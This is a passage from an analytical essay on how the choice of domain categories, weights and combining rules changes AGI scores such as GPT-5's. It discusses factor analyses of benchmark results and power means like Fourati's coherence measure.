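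Under McGrew's full older list of sixteen abilities, long-term memory becomes one domain, speed becomes three and knowledge becomes two. If GPT-5 scores 9 on both kinds of knowledge, its total is 56% over the twelve abilities that don't involve the body, touch or smell. Including the other four, with a score of zero on each, lowers it to 42%.

### The principle of indifference

Probability theory has an old version of this problem. Under the principle of indifference, possibilities should get equal probability if there is no reason to think any is more likely than another. Suppose a ball is hidden in a box and you know nothing about its colour. If you list the possibilities as "red" and "not red", the probability of red is 1/2. If you list them as "red", "blue" and "some other colour", it is 1/3, even though you know nothing more about the ball.

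Equal domain weights have the same weakness when evaluators justify them by saying that nobody knows which abilities matter most. If an evaluator weights "memory" and "mathematics" equally, memory gets half the weight, but splitting memory into "storage" and "retrieval" raises its share to two-thirds, even though the evaluator has learned nothing about its importance.

John Maynard Keynes, in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), proposed restricting the principle of indifference to possibilities that can't be divided further into possibilities of the same kind. Broad abilities don't meet that condition, since each contains several narrow ones. Using CHC theory's more than 80 narrow abilities instead doesn't solve the problem, because researchers can divide many of those too.

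The principle works best where a symmetry justifies it. A die has six faces of the same size and shape, so treating them alike is reasonable. Factor analysis provides no comparable symmetry for abilities. It can show that hearing and reasoning are distinct, but not that they are equally large shares of intelligence.

Splitting or merging categories is less of a problem for the breadth argument for equal weights, because that argument isn't based on ignorance of the right weights. But any list of roughly ten reasonably different domains keeps one strength from dominating the total, so the argument gives an evaluator no reason to choose one such list over another.

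### Nested weights and the Minimal Cognitive Grid

One remedy is to fix the weight of a large group first and then divide it among the group's members. Hendrycks and colleagues do this within each domain. Mathematics is worth 10% however many parts it has, so splitting it further can't change GPT-5's 57%. An evaluator could do the same for groups of domains, for example by giving long-term memory 10% and dividing that between storage and retrieval.

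Nested weights still require someone to choose the groups and how much each counts. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (Donvito and Lieto, 2026) uses nested weights in the Minimal Cognitive Grid, a framework that rates how closely an artificial system resembles human cognition. One part of the rating, called generality, takes its categories from CHC theory. Four cognitive domains share half the weight: quantitative knowledge, fluid reasoning, visual processing, and language and verbal knowledge. The other half goes to sensory and motor ability, which combines smell, touch, the sense of the body's position and skilled movement.

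generality = ½ × (average of the four cognitive domains) + ½ × (sensory and motor score)

Donvito and Lieto justify giving sensory and motor ability half the weight by citing research on embodied cognition, which holds that thinking is rooted in perceiving and acting on the world. They score each domain 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether a system covers it. Large language models get 1 in all four cognitive domains and 0 for sensory and motor ability, so their generality score is 0.5. Donvito and Lieto also report a score of 0.8 when all five domains are weighted equally.

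Every system in the comparison scored zero for sensory and motor ability. Reducing that domain's weight from a half to a fifth therefore multiplies every total score by 1.6 and leaves the ranking unchanged. The change matters only for judging how close a system is to full generality. When the domain carries half the weight, a system without a body cannot score above 0.5.

The same categories can be applied to GPT-5's AGI Score results. GPT-5 averages 8.3 out of 10 for language and verbal knowledge, which covers general knowledge, reading and writing, and hearing. It gets 10 for mathematics, 7 for reasoning, 4 for vision and 0 for sensory and motor ability. Its total is 37% with the nested weights and 59% with five equal weights.

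Neither figure reflects the system's inability to store new memories. Donvito and Lieto leave memory and speed out of generality because they expect another part of the grid to capture them. That part compares a system's accuracy, errors and response times with people's, so it tests long-term memory only if one of the chosen tasks requires it.

How domains are grouped can affect the score as much as how the groups are weighted. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* puts eight of the ten AGI domains into two groups and leaves out vision and hearing. Reasoning, working memory and speed form the fluid group, where GPT-5 scores 46.7%. Knowledge, literacy, mathematics and the two long-term memory domains form the crystallised group, where it scores 66.0%. The unweighted average of the two group scores is 56%.

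Moving the two long-term memory domains into the fluid group changes that group's score to 36.0% and the other group's to 96.7%, and the average rises to 66%. Long-term memory still counts for 20% of the total. But knowledge, literacy and mathematics now make up half the total by themselves, so the weight of each rises from 10% to 17%, while the weights of reasoning, working memory and speed each fall from 17% to 10%.

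The paper combines the groups with a formula modelled on IQ scoring and divides the result by a human baseline. This ratio is .543 with the original groups, .658 after the move, and .719 if the memory domains are dropped. Adding vision and hearing to either group changes the ratio by less than .03.

### Smaller weights for correlated categories

If two categories measure nearly the same thing, an evaluator could give each of them less weight. A simple way is to add up each category's correlations with every category, including its correlation of 1 with itself, and make its weight proportional to one divided by that sum. Two identical categories that are unrelated to everything else then each get half the weight that one would have had alone, so duplicating a category doesn't increase its total weight.

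The method works poorly for human abilities because they are never that neatly separated. Suppose the five branches of mathematics correlate at .8 with one another, and every other pair of domains correlates at .5. Each branch's correlations sum to 8.7, and those of each of the other nine domains sum to 7.5. Mathematics still gets 32% of the total weight, compared with 36% under equal weights, and GPT-5 still scores 68%.

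A stronger method chooses the weights so that every category has the same covariance with the total. A category that correlates strongly with others then gets little weight. In the same example, the weight of mathematics falls to 14% and GPT-5's total score falls to 59%, close to the original 57%.

The stronger method can go too far, as the correlations in *Evidence of Validity for a Newly Developed Digital Cognitive Test Battery* show.

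| Ability | Equal weight | Simple method | Stronger method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval fluency | 20% | 17% | 2% |
| Processing speed | 20% | 18% | 13% |
| Working memory | 20% | 21% | 31% |
| Learning efficiency | 20% | 21% | 24% |
| Visual processing | 20% | 24% | 30% |

Retrieval fluency gets almost no weight because it correlates with most of the other abilities, especially speed. That would make sense if the aim were to avoid repeating information about people, but a machine's score would then hardly depend on whether it can recall what it knows. The adjustment makes little difference to GPT-5's average over its five matching domains, which is about 30% under the first two sets of weights and 29% under the third.

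Like g-loadings, these correlations come from people and may not hold for AI systems. An evaluator who gives two categories less weight because they correlate in people would discard useful information if the categories are separate in an AI system.

### Sensitivity analysis

Organisations that publish composite indices, such as rankings of countries by innovation or quality of life, face the same choices. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, published by the OECD and the European Commission in 2008, recommends two checks. Uncertainty analysis varies the choices behind an index and measures how much the result changes. Sensitivity analysis measures how much of that change each choice causes.

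Donvito and Lieto run a limited version of this test on another part of their grid, which scores whether a system uses the mechanisms that cognitive theories describe. They raise or lower one weight at a time by 30% and rescale the others so the total stays 1. The systems' ranking never changes. Da Pelo and colleagues apply a similar test to Centaur, the language model trained on human decisions, but vary weights at two levels of the grid together. Centaur's overall score, originally 0.42, then ranges from 0.32 to 0.51.

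Splitting mathematics into five domains raises its weight in the AGI Score from 10% to 36%. Changing one domain's weight at a time by 30% would only move that weight to between 7% and 13%, and GPT-5's total would stay between 55% and 59%. That test would make the score look very stable, but it keeps the list of domains fixed.

A better test varies the list of domains. The next table gives GPT-5's total, with equally weighted domains, for all eight combinations of three choices: whether long-term memory is one domain or two, whether speed is one or three, and whether knowledge, literacy and mathematics are separate.

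| Knowledge, literacy and mathematics | Speed | Long-term memory as two domains | Long-term memory as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | One domain | 57.0% | 61.1% |
| Separate | Three domains | 50.0% | 52.7% |
| Merged | One domain | 47.1% | 51.0% |
| Merged | Three domains | 40.7% | 43.0% |

Merging knowledge, literacy and mathematics lowers the total by 9.8 points on average. Splitting speed lowers it by 7.4 points, and merging long-term memory raises it by 3.3. Based on the squares of these average effects, merging knowledge, literacy and mathematics accounts for about 59% of the variance among the eight totals, splitting speed for 34% and merging memory for 6%, so CHC theory's revision of its memory categories matters least of the three. For people who disagree about GPT-5's total, a more useful question is whether knowledge, literacy and mathematics should count separately, since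 all three benefit from training on text.

GPT-4 scores between 18% and 28% on the same eight lists. Its highest score is below GPT-5's lowest, so GPT-5 ranks higher even if the two models are scored on different lists.

An evaluator who reports the range over all defensible lists, here 41% to 61%, has to decide which lists are defensible. Without a limit, the range is uninformative, because enough splitting can bring GPT-5's score close to 0% or 100%. One workable rule is to count two abilities as separate domains only if a published taxonomy places them at the same level. This rule would exclude the 69% total, since CHC theory doesn't treat algebra and calculus as broad abilities. It would still allow both the older and the newer treatment of long-term memory.

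## Weights derived from factor analyses of AI benchmark results

An evaluator who wants statistical weights but distrusts human g-loadings could estimate new loadings from AI systems. The evaluator would build a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, use factor analysis to find each benchmark's loading, and convert the loadings into weights. This avoids assuming that abilities have the same structure in machines as in people.

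Researchers have run factor analyses on AI benchmark results since at least 2023, mostly to find out how many separate abilities models have. Anyone can work out weights for an AGI score from the loadings these researchers publish, though that wasn't their aim.

### From a table of scores to a set of weights

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used scores as of 6 July 2026 from Artificial Analysis, an organisation that runs the same benchmarks on many models. Ninety-six configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting, had scores on all twelve benchmarks in the analysis. Because most scores were percentages but one was a chess-style rating, Zhu standardised them before correlating every pair of benchmarks. All the correlations were positive, and their average of .79 was higher than the .72 correlation between vocabulary and general information in the WAIS-R sample.

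The next step is to decide how many factors to keep. An eigenvalue measures how much variation a factor accounts for, counting each benchmark's variation as 1, so the total for twelve benchmarks is 12. In Zhu's data the largest eigenvalue was 9.53, or 79% of the total, and the next was 0.91. Even random numbers produce some eigenvalues above 1, so Zhu used parallel analysis, which compares the real eigenvalues with those from random tables of the same size. The largest random eigenvalue rarely exceeded 1.79 and the next rarely exceeded 1.57, so only the first factor passed.

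The number of factors found varies with the data and the rule for deciding which factors to keep. Zhu cites an analysis by Maimon and colleagues that found eight factors in the results of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. That analysis used a more lenient rule, keeping every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, along with a threshold for the total variation explained.

The analyst then extracts the factors by factor analysis or a related method, principal component analysis. Kearns points out that principal component analysis treats all variation in the scores as shared. If a benchmark's odd answer format lowers some models' scores, the effect ends up in the estimate of their ability. Factor analysis instead assigns such effects to an error term for that benchmark.

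With two or more factors, the analyst also has to rotate them, because many sets of loadings fit the same correlations equally well. Suppose two benchmarks both load .80 on factor A, and load .30 and −.30 on factor B. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives loadings of .78 and .35 for one benchmark and .35 and .78 for the other. Both versions predict a correlation of .55 between the benchmarks and account for 73% of the variation in each benchmark. An evaluator who took the weights from factor A would weight the benchmarks equally before the rotation but give one more than twice the weight of the other after it.

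Analysts usually choose the rotation that makes each benchmark load mainly on one factor. This helps them name the factors, but it can leave none of them measuring general ability. Zhu extracted three factors and tried to predict models' scores on four benchmarks of professional work and tool use, each time from the other eleven benchmarks. A plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation, while the leading factor alone explained only 11%, probably because rotation had spread general ability over all three. The three factors together explained 81%, but their small advantage over the average held for linear prediction methods and reversed for methods based on decision trees.

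Haznitrama and colleagues published loadings for 156 models on ten benchmarks, also from Artificial Analysis. Parallel analysis again supported a single factor, so rotation did not apply. The table converts these loadings into weights using the two formulas applied earlier to human g-loadings. The first gives weights proportional to λ, and the second gives factor-score weights proportional to λ/(1 − λ²).

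| Benchmark | What it tests | Loading | Proportional weight | Factor-score weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | .943 | 10.9% | 20.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | .926 | 10.7% | 15.7% |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | .922 | 10.7% | 14.8% |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | .875 | 10.1% | 9.0% |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | .870 | 10.1% | 8.6% |
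| IFBench | Following instructions | .861 | 10.0% | 8.0% |
| Terminal-Bench | Tasks at a command line | .834 | 9.7% | 6.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many subjects | .825 | 9.5% | 6.2% |
| τ-Bench | Customer service with tools | .818 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions | .768 | 8.9% | 4.5% |

Factor-score weights give half the total to three of the ten benchmarks, one on science questions and two on programming. This hardly affects how models rank. If the one-factor model is correct, totals with equal weights and totals with factor-score weights correlate at .997, another example of Dawes's flat maximum. The choice of weights has a larger effect on the totals themselves. A model that scores 90% on those three benchmarks and 50% on the other seven has a total of 62% with equal weights and 70% with factor-score weights.

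### How many factors researchers have found

The earliest analysis of this kind, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), covered 27 tasks and 29 language models released between June 2021 and January 2023. Burnell and colleagues found three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension accounted for 33% of the variation the tasks shared, and correlated at .51 with reasoning and .43 with language modelling. According to Kearns, the factor model scored .70 on a standard index of fit for which researchers usually require at least .90, and Burnell and colleagues attributed this to the small sample.

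Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used far more language models. They started with 3,862 from a public leaderboard and kept 591 after removing near-duplicates, with scores on twelve tests. They also tested CHC theory directly by sorting the tests into fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and domain-specific knowledge. A statistical model with those four categories did not fit acceptably. The statistical model that did fit had a general factor, which had an average loading of .81 and accounted for 65.6% of the variation, and a smaller factor that combined reading and writing with domain-specific knowledge.

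Ilić and Gignac ask in their subtitle whether such results indicate artificial general intelligence or achievement. Psychologists use "achievement" for what someone has learned and "intelligence" for something closer to the capacity to learn and to solve new problems. Models trained on more text might do better on every exam because their training covered more of the material, and the scores would correlate just as they would if those models reasoned better. Ilić and Gignac left the question open, and final scores alone can't settle it. An AGI definition can give credit for both intelligence and achievement, but a total weighted by these factor loadings might measure how much training a model has had.

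Analyses from 2026 have mostly found one dominant factor.

| Analysis | Models | Scores analysed | Share of the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 tasks | 33% of shared variation |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 tests | 65.6% of all variation |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 sets of reasoning and language puzzles | 72% of shared variation |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% of all variation |
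| Beaty and colleagues | 83 | 6 kinds of creative task | 81.5% of all variation |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 benchmarks | 74.5% of shared variation, with three factors extracted |

The percentages in the last column aren't strictly comparable, because some leave out the variation specific to each benchmark and others include it. They also depend on how the data were prepared. Beaty and colleagues averaged 67 data sets into six domains before the analysis, which removes much of the noise in individual tests and so strengthens the correlations.

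Their result also complicates the idea of a single general ability. The six creative domains loaded between .87 and .94 on one factor, which remained after Beaty and colleagues removed the variance that a fluid reasoning test could predict. Yet models' overall creativity scores correlated at only .55 with that reasoning test and .62 with a general knowledge test. Measurement error partly explains why these correlations are not higher, but an evaluator who finds one strong factor in a set of creative tasks or exams has learned little about how many factors a wider set would need.

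### Model size and release date

A general factor can appear without any general ability. Suppose four small models score 20% or 30% on each of two benchmarks, and four large models score 70% or 80%, with every combination of scores occurring once in each group. Within each group, the two benchmarks are uncorrelated. Across all eight models the correlation is .96, because the large models do better on both.

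AI models vary widely in size, measured by the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The models that Burnell and colleagues studied ranged from 410 million to 530 billion parameters. In that study, the comprehension factor correlated at .70 with the logarithm of size. In Ilić and Gignac's data, size accounted for 25% of the variation in the general factor.

Kearns therefore builds size into the statistical model as a cause of ability:

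ability = w × log(size) + remainder

score = loading × ability + error

The scores are first transformed to allow for lucky guesses and slower progress near full marks. Kearns fitted this model to the results of 4,395 AI models on 19 sets of puzzles. It matched the data better than ordinary factor analysis and no longer produced the dominant factor. It also predicted results on puzzles left out of the analysis better than a method based on principal components. However, size didn't explain all of the correlation in Kearns's data, since Zhu reports that subtracting what size predicts lowered the average only from .64 to .48.

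Companies now seldom publish the size of their leading models, so Zhu used release dates instead. Release dates accounted for about half the variation in the largest of the three factors. After Zhu subtracted the part of each benchmark score that release date predicts, that factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −5 to 33 percentage points, so the data are also compatible with no drop.

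Beaty and colleagues found that larger models also tended to be more creative. Among 42 models with published sizes, overall creativity correlated at .69 with the total number of parameters and at .37 with the number in use at any one time, which in many recent models is much smaller than the total.

It is unclear whether evaluators should remove the effects of model size or release date before calculating the weights. Newer and larger models may really be better at nearly everything, and Zhu notes that the component linked to release date contains real progress. However, leaving size in gives the largest weights to the benchmarks that correlate most strongly with it, while removing size or date produces weights that describe what distinguishes models of the same size or age.

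### Families of related models

Factor analysis treats each row of the table as a separate case, like each person in a sample, but many AI models are variants of one another. Developers train someone else's released model a little further, or offer the same model at several reasoning settings. Even unrelated companies train on much of the same text.

If a table has 100 models in ten families, and the ten members of each family have identical scores, it holds only ten independent cases. A correlation of .80 has a 95% interval of about .72 to .86 with 100 independent models, but about .34 to .95 with ten. Models in a real family differ somewhat, so the true uncertainty lies between these two cases.

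The choice of rows can affect the estimates as well as their precision. When Zhu kept only one row per underlying model, reducing the complete rows from 96 to 89, the largest factor's share rose from 74.5% to 90.2%. Both figures suggest a dominant factor, but weights that depend on finer details of the analysis are unlikely to be stable.

In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin and colleagues (2025) studied more than 1,500 models on six benchmarks and treated the base model from which each was developed as a common cause of its scores. After accounting for this, they inferred a chain of three capabilities, in which general problem-solving contributes to instruction following, which in turn contributes to mathematical reasoning. If that is right, a capability's loading may reflect both its own importance and the influence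 of an earlier one. But the causal interpretation depends on assumptions about how capabilities produce scores, and the six benchmarks cover only a small part of the ten AGI domains.

Kearns notes that companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests. If they hold back models that are strong on some benchmarks and weak on others, benchmark scores will be more strongly correlated across the released models than across all the models they trained.

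### The choice of benchmarks

A benchmark's loading depends on which other benchmarks are in the analysis. Suppose an evaluator has one test each of programming, mathematics, reading and vision, and every pair correlates at .50. All four tests have the same loading, so each gets 25% of the weight. The evaluator then adds three more programming tests that correlate at .90 with the original one and with each other, and at .50 with the rest. Programming now makes up four of the seven tests, so equal weights would give it 57%. Weights proportional to the loadings on the first principal component give it 65%, because the programming tests' high correlations with one another raise their loadings relative to the other tests.

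Factor-based weights are higher for abilities that correlate strongly with others, whereas the earlier methods for correcting overlap gave those abilities less weight. This is useful for getting the best estimate of a common factor, since a test that correlates strongly with the rest is a more reliable sign of that factor. But it conflicts with the aim of Hendrycks and colleagues, who want to measure breadth.

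Factor analysis can give an ability such as vision little or no weight. Zhu left out the only benchmark that used images, because too few models had taken it and requiring it would have cut the number of complete rows from 96 to at most 66. The ten benchmarks in the table of loadings have no images either. Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten models on Raven's puzzles shown as pictures, and the scores correlated at only .09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. If .09 were the loading of the Raven's test, adding the test to the table would give it a factor-score weight of about 0.2%.

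Ten models are far too few to make that figure reliable, and its 95% interval runs from about −.57 to .68. But if a larger sample confirmed it, the picture puzzles would be measuring something the standard benchmarks miss, which would be a reason to include them in a test of breadth.

### Abilities that every model has or lacks

Factor analysis relies on differences between scores, so it misses abilities that nearly all people have and, when applied to AI models, abilities that no model has. Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero for long-term memory storage. If every other model of the time had also scored zero, an analyst would have had to drop that domain. Spreading its weight equally over the other nine would raise GPT-5's total from 57% to 63%, because the zero would no longer count.

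Typical benchmarks would remove more than that, since they come closest to measuring four of the ten domains: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, and reasoning. With equal weights on those four and none on the rest, GPT-5 scores 90% and GPT-4 45%.

The weight of an ability also changes as models acquire it. The next table assumes that general ability follows a bell curve and that a model passes a test whenever its general ability is above a threshold. The last column gives λ/(1 − λ²), using the correlation as the test's loading λ.

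| Share of models that pass | Correlation with general ability | Factor-score weight before rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| None | Undefined | None |
| 1% | .27 | 0.29 |
| 10% | .58 | 0.89 |
| 50% | .80 | 2.20 |
| 90% | .58 | 0.89 |
| 99% | .27 | 0.29 |
| All | Undefined | None |

The test depends on general ability in the same way in every row, but it gets more than seven times as much weight when half the models pass as when only 1% do. As models improve, its weight rises and then falls towards zero. Most benchmarks give a range of scores rather than a pass or a fail, but their variation also shrinks when most models score close to zero or full marks. Zhu cites a review by Akhtar and colleagues which found that nearly half of sixty benchmarks were already saturated, meaning they could no longer separate the best models.

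Recalculating the weights every year would therefore change GPT-5's total every year, even though its answers stayed the same. Fixing the weights in one year would avoid this, but the choice of year would then determine which abilities count. A minimum weight for each domain would keep memory storage, the ability that models most obviously lack, in the total, but its weight would then come from the evaluator's judgement rather than the data.

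### A general factor and a jagged profile

A strong general factor is compatible with the jagged profile that Hendrycks and colleagues report. Even when 75% of the variation comes from one factor, a model can be much better at some things than others, as these four invented models show.

| | Knowledge | Mathematics | Vision | Memory storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 50% | 10% | 0% |
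| Model B | 70% | 60% | 20% | 1% |
| Model C | 80% | 70% | 30% | 2% |
| Model D | 90% | 80% | 40% | 3% |

Every pair of columns correlates perfectly, so one factor accounts for all the variation between the models. Each model is far better at knowledge than at memory, but the correlations don't reflect this gap because they compare each score with the average of its own column. Measured in standard deviations, Model D is equally far above the other models in all four columns, so its profile is flat relative to theirs but jagged relative to that of a well-educated adult, who would score high in every column. Raising every memory score by 50 points would remove much of the unevenness without changing any correlation, loading or weight.

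Haznitrama and colleagues, for example, tested models and people on a box-opening game. In the easier version, GLM 4.5V got a perfect score when given the boxes as text and zero when given them only as pictures. The format made no significant difference for the people tested.

Models can also differ in their relative strengths and weaknesses, because a general factor that explains 75% of the variation in scores leaves 25% specific to individual benchmarks. If ten benchmarks each load .87 on the factor and scores are normally distributed, a typical model's standardized scores differ by more than one standard deviation in about seven of the 45 possible pairs of benchmarks.

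Beaty and colleagues found differences of this kind even though the factor in their data was stronger. Kimi K2.5 came first of 83 models in creative problem solving but wasn't among the top five in any of the other five domains. Gemma 4 31B ranked ninth overall but reached the top five in three domains. Still, on the five tasks given to both people and models, people's creativity varied more across kinds of task than the models' did.

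## How jagged profiles score under different combining rules

The AGI Score adds up its domain scores, so a system that scores zero in one domain can make up for it with points in others. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a system with amnesia that scores 90% overall and zero for memory storage. That system must have full marks in the other nine domains, and it would tie with one that scores nine out of ten points in every domain.

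Many well-known AI benchmarks combine task scores by taking the arithmetic mean by default, according to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026), which notes that critics object to adding scores whose improvements may not be comparable. Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that even if a five-point gain means the same in law as in mathematics, an evaluator still has to decide whether a gain in one may offset a failure in the other. For a law firm, skill in mathematics doesn't make up for a citation that nobody can find. Reynolds accepts a weighted sum as a description of test results, but not for a use in which one failure is enough to rule a system out.

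### From the average to the weakest link

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fares Fourati of KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia, places the arithmetic mean in a family of rules called power means. For domain scores s₁ to sₙ between 0 and 1, the formula is

Mₚ = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

The exponent p controls how much a high score in one domain can make up for a low score in another. Suppose a system scores 90% in one domain and 40% in a second.

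- At p = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean, 65%.
- As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, the square root of .90 × .40, which is 60%.
- At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, 55%.
- As p falls further, the result approaches the lower of the two scores, 40%.

Fourati considers the arithmetic mean too lenient. The minimum is too strict, because it ignores every improvement outside the weakest domain. His own measure, which he describes as coherence-based, averages Mₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1. He replaces any score of zero with one millionth, because a zero would require dividing by zero when p is negative.

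The first two columns of results below are his, and he used the earlier GPT-5 total of 58%. The other two apply his formula to the 90% system without memory storage and to the evenly skilled model from earlier, which has six points in seven domains and five in the other three.

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | No memory storage, full marks elsewhere | Evenly skilled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 27% | 58% | 90% | 57% |
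| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% | 81% | 57% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% | 25% | 57% |
| p = −0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 57% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 57% |
| Average over p from −1 to 1 | 7% | 24% | 38% | 57% |

The choice of rule can reverse a ranking. The system without memory storage scores far above the evenly skilled model under the arithmetic mean and far below it under the geometric mean. The two score equally when p is about 0.17, so changing p from 0.1 to 0.2 changes which system counts as more general, though few people would have a firm opinion on which value to use.

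Fourati also simulated a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% for memory storage and is otherwise unchanged, and he reports that its coherence score rises substantially. On the current 57% profile, the same change would raise the arithmetic mean from 57% to 60% and the coherence score from 23% to 54%. A storage score of only 10% would raise the coherence score to 48%.

The simulation illustrates how the formula works. He takes it to illustrate how general intelligence is structured, but nothing in it shows the improved system doing better at any other task. A system that could remember a little might well become much more useful, but someone would have to build and test one to find out.

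### What to do with a zero

The formula's floor, the lowest value it accepts for a domain, is one millionth. This is meant to be too small to matter, and it doesn't matter for a domain with any points at all. But GPT-5 has a domain with zero points, so its overall score depends on the floor. The next table recalculates that score on the 57% profile with two different floors.

| Rule | Floor of one millionth | Floor of 1% |
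|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 57% | 57% |
| p = 0.5 | 49% | 50% |
| Geometric mean | 15% | 39% |
| p = −0.5 | 0% | 20% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 9% |
| Average over p from −1 to 1 | 23% | 36% |

With ten domains and one zero, the geometric mean is proportional to the tenth root of the floor. Making the floor a thousand times smaller therefore halves the score, and a floor of one billionth would give GPT-5 about 8%. Test results give no reason to prefer one of these floors over another. Fourati sensibly suggests that the floor could stand for the lowest ability a test can detect, but a ten-point test can't detect an ability of one millionth, so 1% would be easier to defend on that interpretation.

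The comparison between the two models depends less on the choice of floor than the percentages do. Raising the floor to 1% gives GPT-4 a coherence score of about 12%, and GPT-5 still scores roughly three times as high.

An evaluator could also take a geometric mean without a floor, so that a zero in any component makes the whole score zero. *When Agents Fail* (2026), a study of AI agents, uses this rule in one of its indices. The rule avoids the need for an arbitrary floor, but if it were applied to the AGI Score, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score 0%, even though GPT-5 is better in seven domains and worse in none.

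The zeros arise partly because the pass marks give no points for a near miss. A system that narrowly misses every pass mark in a domain loses at most ten points when an evaluator adds the scores, but it can lose most of its overall score under the geometric mean.

Merging categories also affects the geometric mean much more than the arithmetic mean. Treating long-term memory as one domain adds only four points to GPT-5's arithmetic mean but raises its geometric mean from 15% to 54%. The geometric mean rises so much because the profile no longer contains a zero, even though GPT-5 still can't remember anything new.

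The evaluator also has to decide at which level to stop adding scores. Hendrycks and colleagues add up points within each domain, so in GPT-5's 70% for reasoning, points for deduction already make up for its failure on the card-sorting test. In an appendix, Fourati applies the geometric mean within the domains, which lowers reasoning to 19% with the original weights for its five parts and to 5% with equal weights. He concludes that even 24% is an upper bound on GPT-5's general competence. But under this rule, failing one test worth a single point can lower a domain from 70% to 19%, so the drop reflects the rule more than how well GPT-5 reasons.

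Finally, the average depends on the range of p. GPT-5 scores almost nothing when p is negative, so averaging from −1 to 1 gives it 23%, while averaging from 0 to 1 would give it 45%.

### Low scores above zero

Power means behave better when a profile has no zeros. Fourati also applied them to published results on 17 benchmarks, including tests of science, programming and understanding computer screens. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025, had a coherence score of 67%. Its arithmetic mean works out at 72%, so the penalty for unevenness is modest, and the floor has no effect.

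The order of two other models in the same table does depend on the rule.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest mathematics contest problems | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Screen understanding | 36.2% | 3.5% |
| Arithmetic mean of all 17 benchmarks | 57% | 58% |
| Geometric mean | 42% | 40% |
| Harmonic mean | 17% | 11% |

GPT-5.1 has a slightly higher average score than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the higher harmonic mean, which penalises low scores more. The mathematics contest contributes more to the gap in harmonic means than screen understanding does, even though GPT-5.1 trails by only 0.6 percentage points on the contest (1.0% to 1.6%) and by almost 33 points on screen understanding (3.5% to 36.2%). This is because the harmonic mean uses the reciprocals of the scores. The difference between 1/0.010 and 1/0.016 is about 38, while the difference between 1/0.035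 and 1/0.362 is about 26. A single extra contest problem solved by luck could change the result.

The same difficulty arises in software benchmarks. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined SWE-fficiency, a set of 498 tasks in which AI agents try to make existing programs run faster. Its leaderboard combines the results with a harmonic mean. The ten worst tasks, 2% of the set, accounted for between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight in an agent's score. When the researchers capped the penalty for very poor results, six of the eight agents they compared changed rank.

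### The match with ARC-AGI-2

Fourati supports his measure by comparing its scores with results on two benchmarks. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, two versions of GPT-5 solved about 18% and 10%, closer to GPT-5's 24% on his measure than to its 58% from simple addition. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, GPT-4 scored about 6%, close to its 7% on his measure.

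The coherence score and the ARC-AGI-2 results can be close without measuring the same thing, so neither confirms the other. The percentage of puzzles a model solves depends on how difficult the designers made them, and GPT-5 could have scored 80% on an easier set. The coherence score depends on the floor. With a floor of 1%, it would have been 36%, twice the better of the two ARC-AGI-2 results.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* reports that the best entry in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition solved 24% of a private set of puzzles. That is exactly GPT-5's coherence score, but people can build an entry to solve only these puzzles, so a match with the coherence score proves little.

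It would be stronger evidence if, across many models, those with higher coherence scores consistently solved more puzzles. The two measures would then support each other even if the percentages were far apart. Two models can't establish such a pattern, particularly when one is better than the other at nearly everything. The percentages also don't match for Gemini 3 Pro in Fourati's own appendix. Its coherence score is 67%, but it solved only 31.1% of ARC-AGI-2, even though ARC-AGI-2 is one of the 17 benchmarks in that score.

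ARC-AGI-2 results rose from 18% to 31% within months, and the puzzles don't require long-term memory. With a floor of one millionth on domain scores, a system with no memory storage can't get a coherence score above 38%, even with full marks in the other nine domains. Once such a system solves more than 38% of the puzzles, each further improvement widens the gap between its puzzle score and its coherence score. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the successor, ARC-AGI-3, which is well above that ceiling. If Astra stores as little as GPT-5 did, a high puzzle score and a low coherence score are both correct, since they measure different things.

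### A pass mark in every domain

Because no domain can score above 100%, any power mean reaches 100% only when every domain does. The AGI definition is therefore non-compensatory when deciding whether a system is AGI, even though it adds up points to measure progress. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* interprets the definition this way, requiring parity across the whole profile. Under that interpretation, GPT-5 passes in two domains, mathematics and reading/writing. Fourati disagrees with Hendrycks and colleagues only about what to report for systems that fail.

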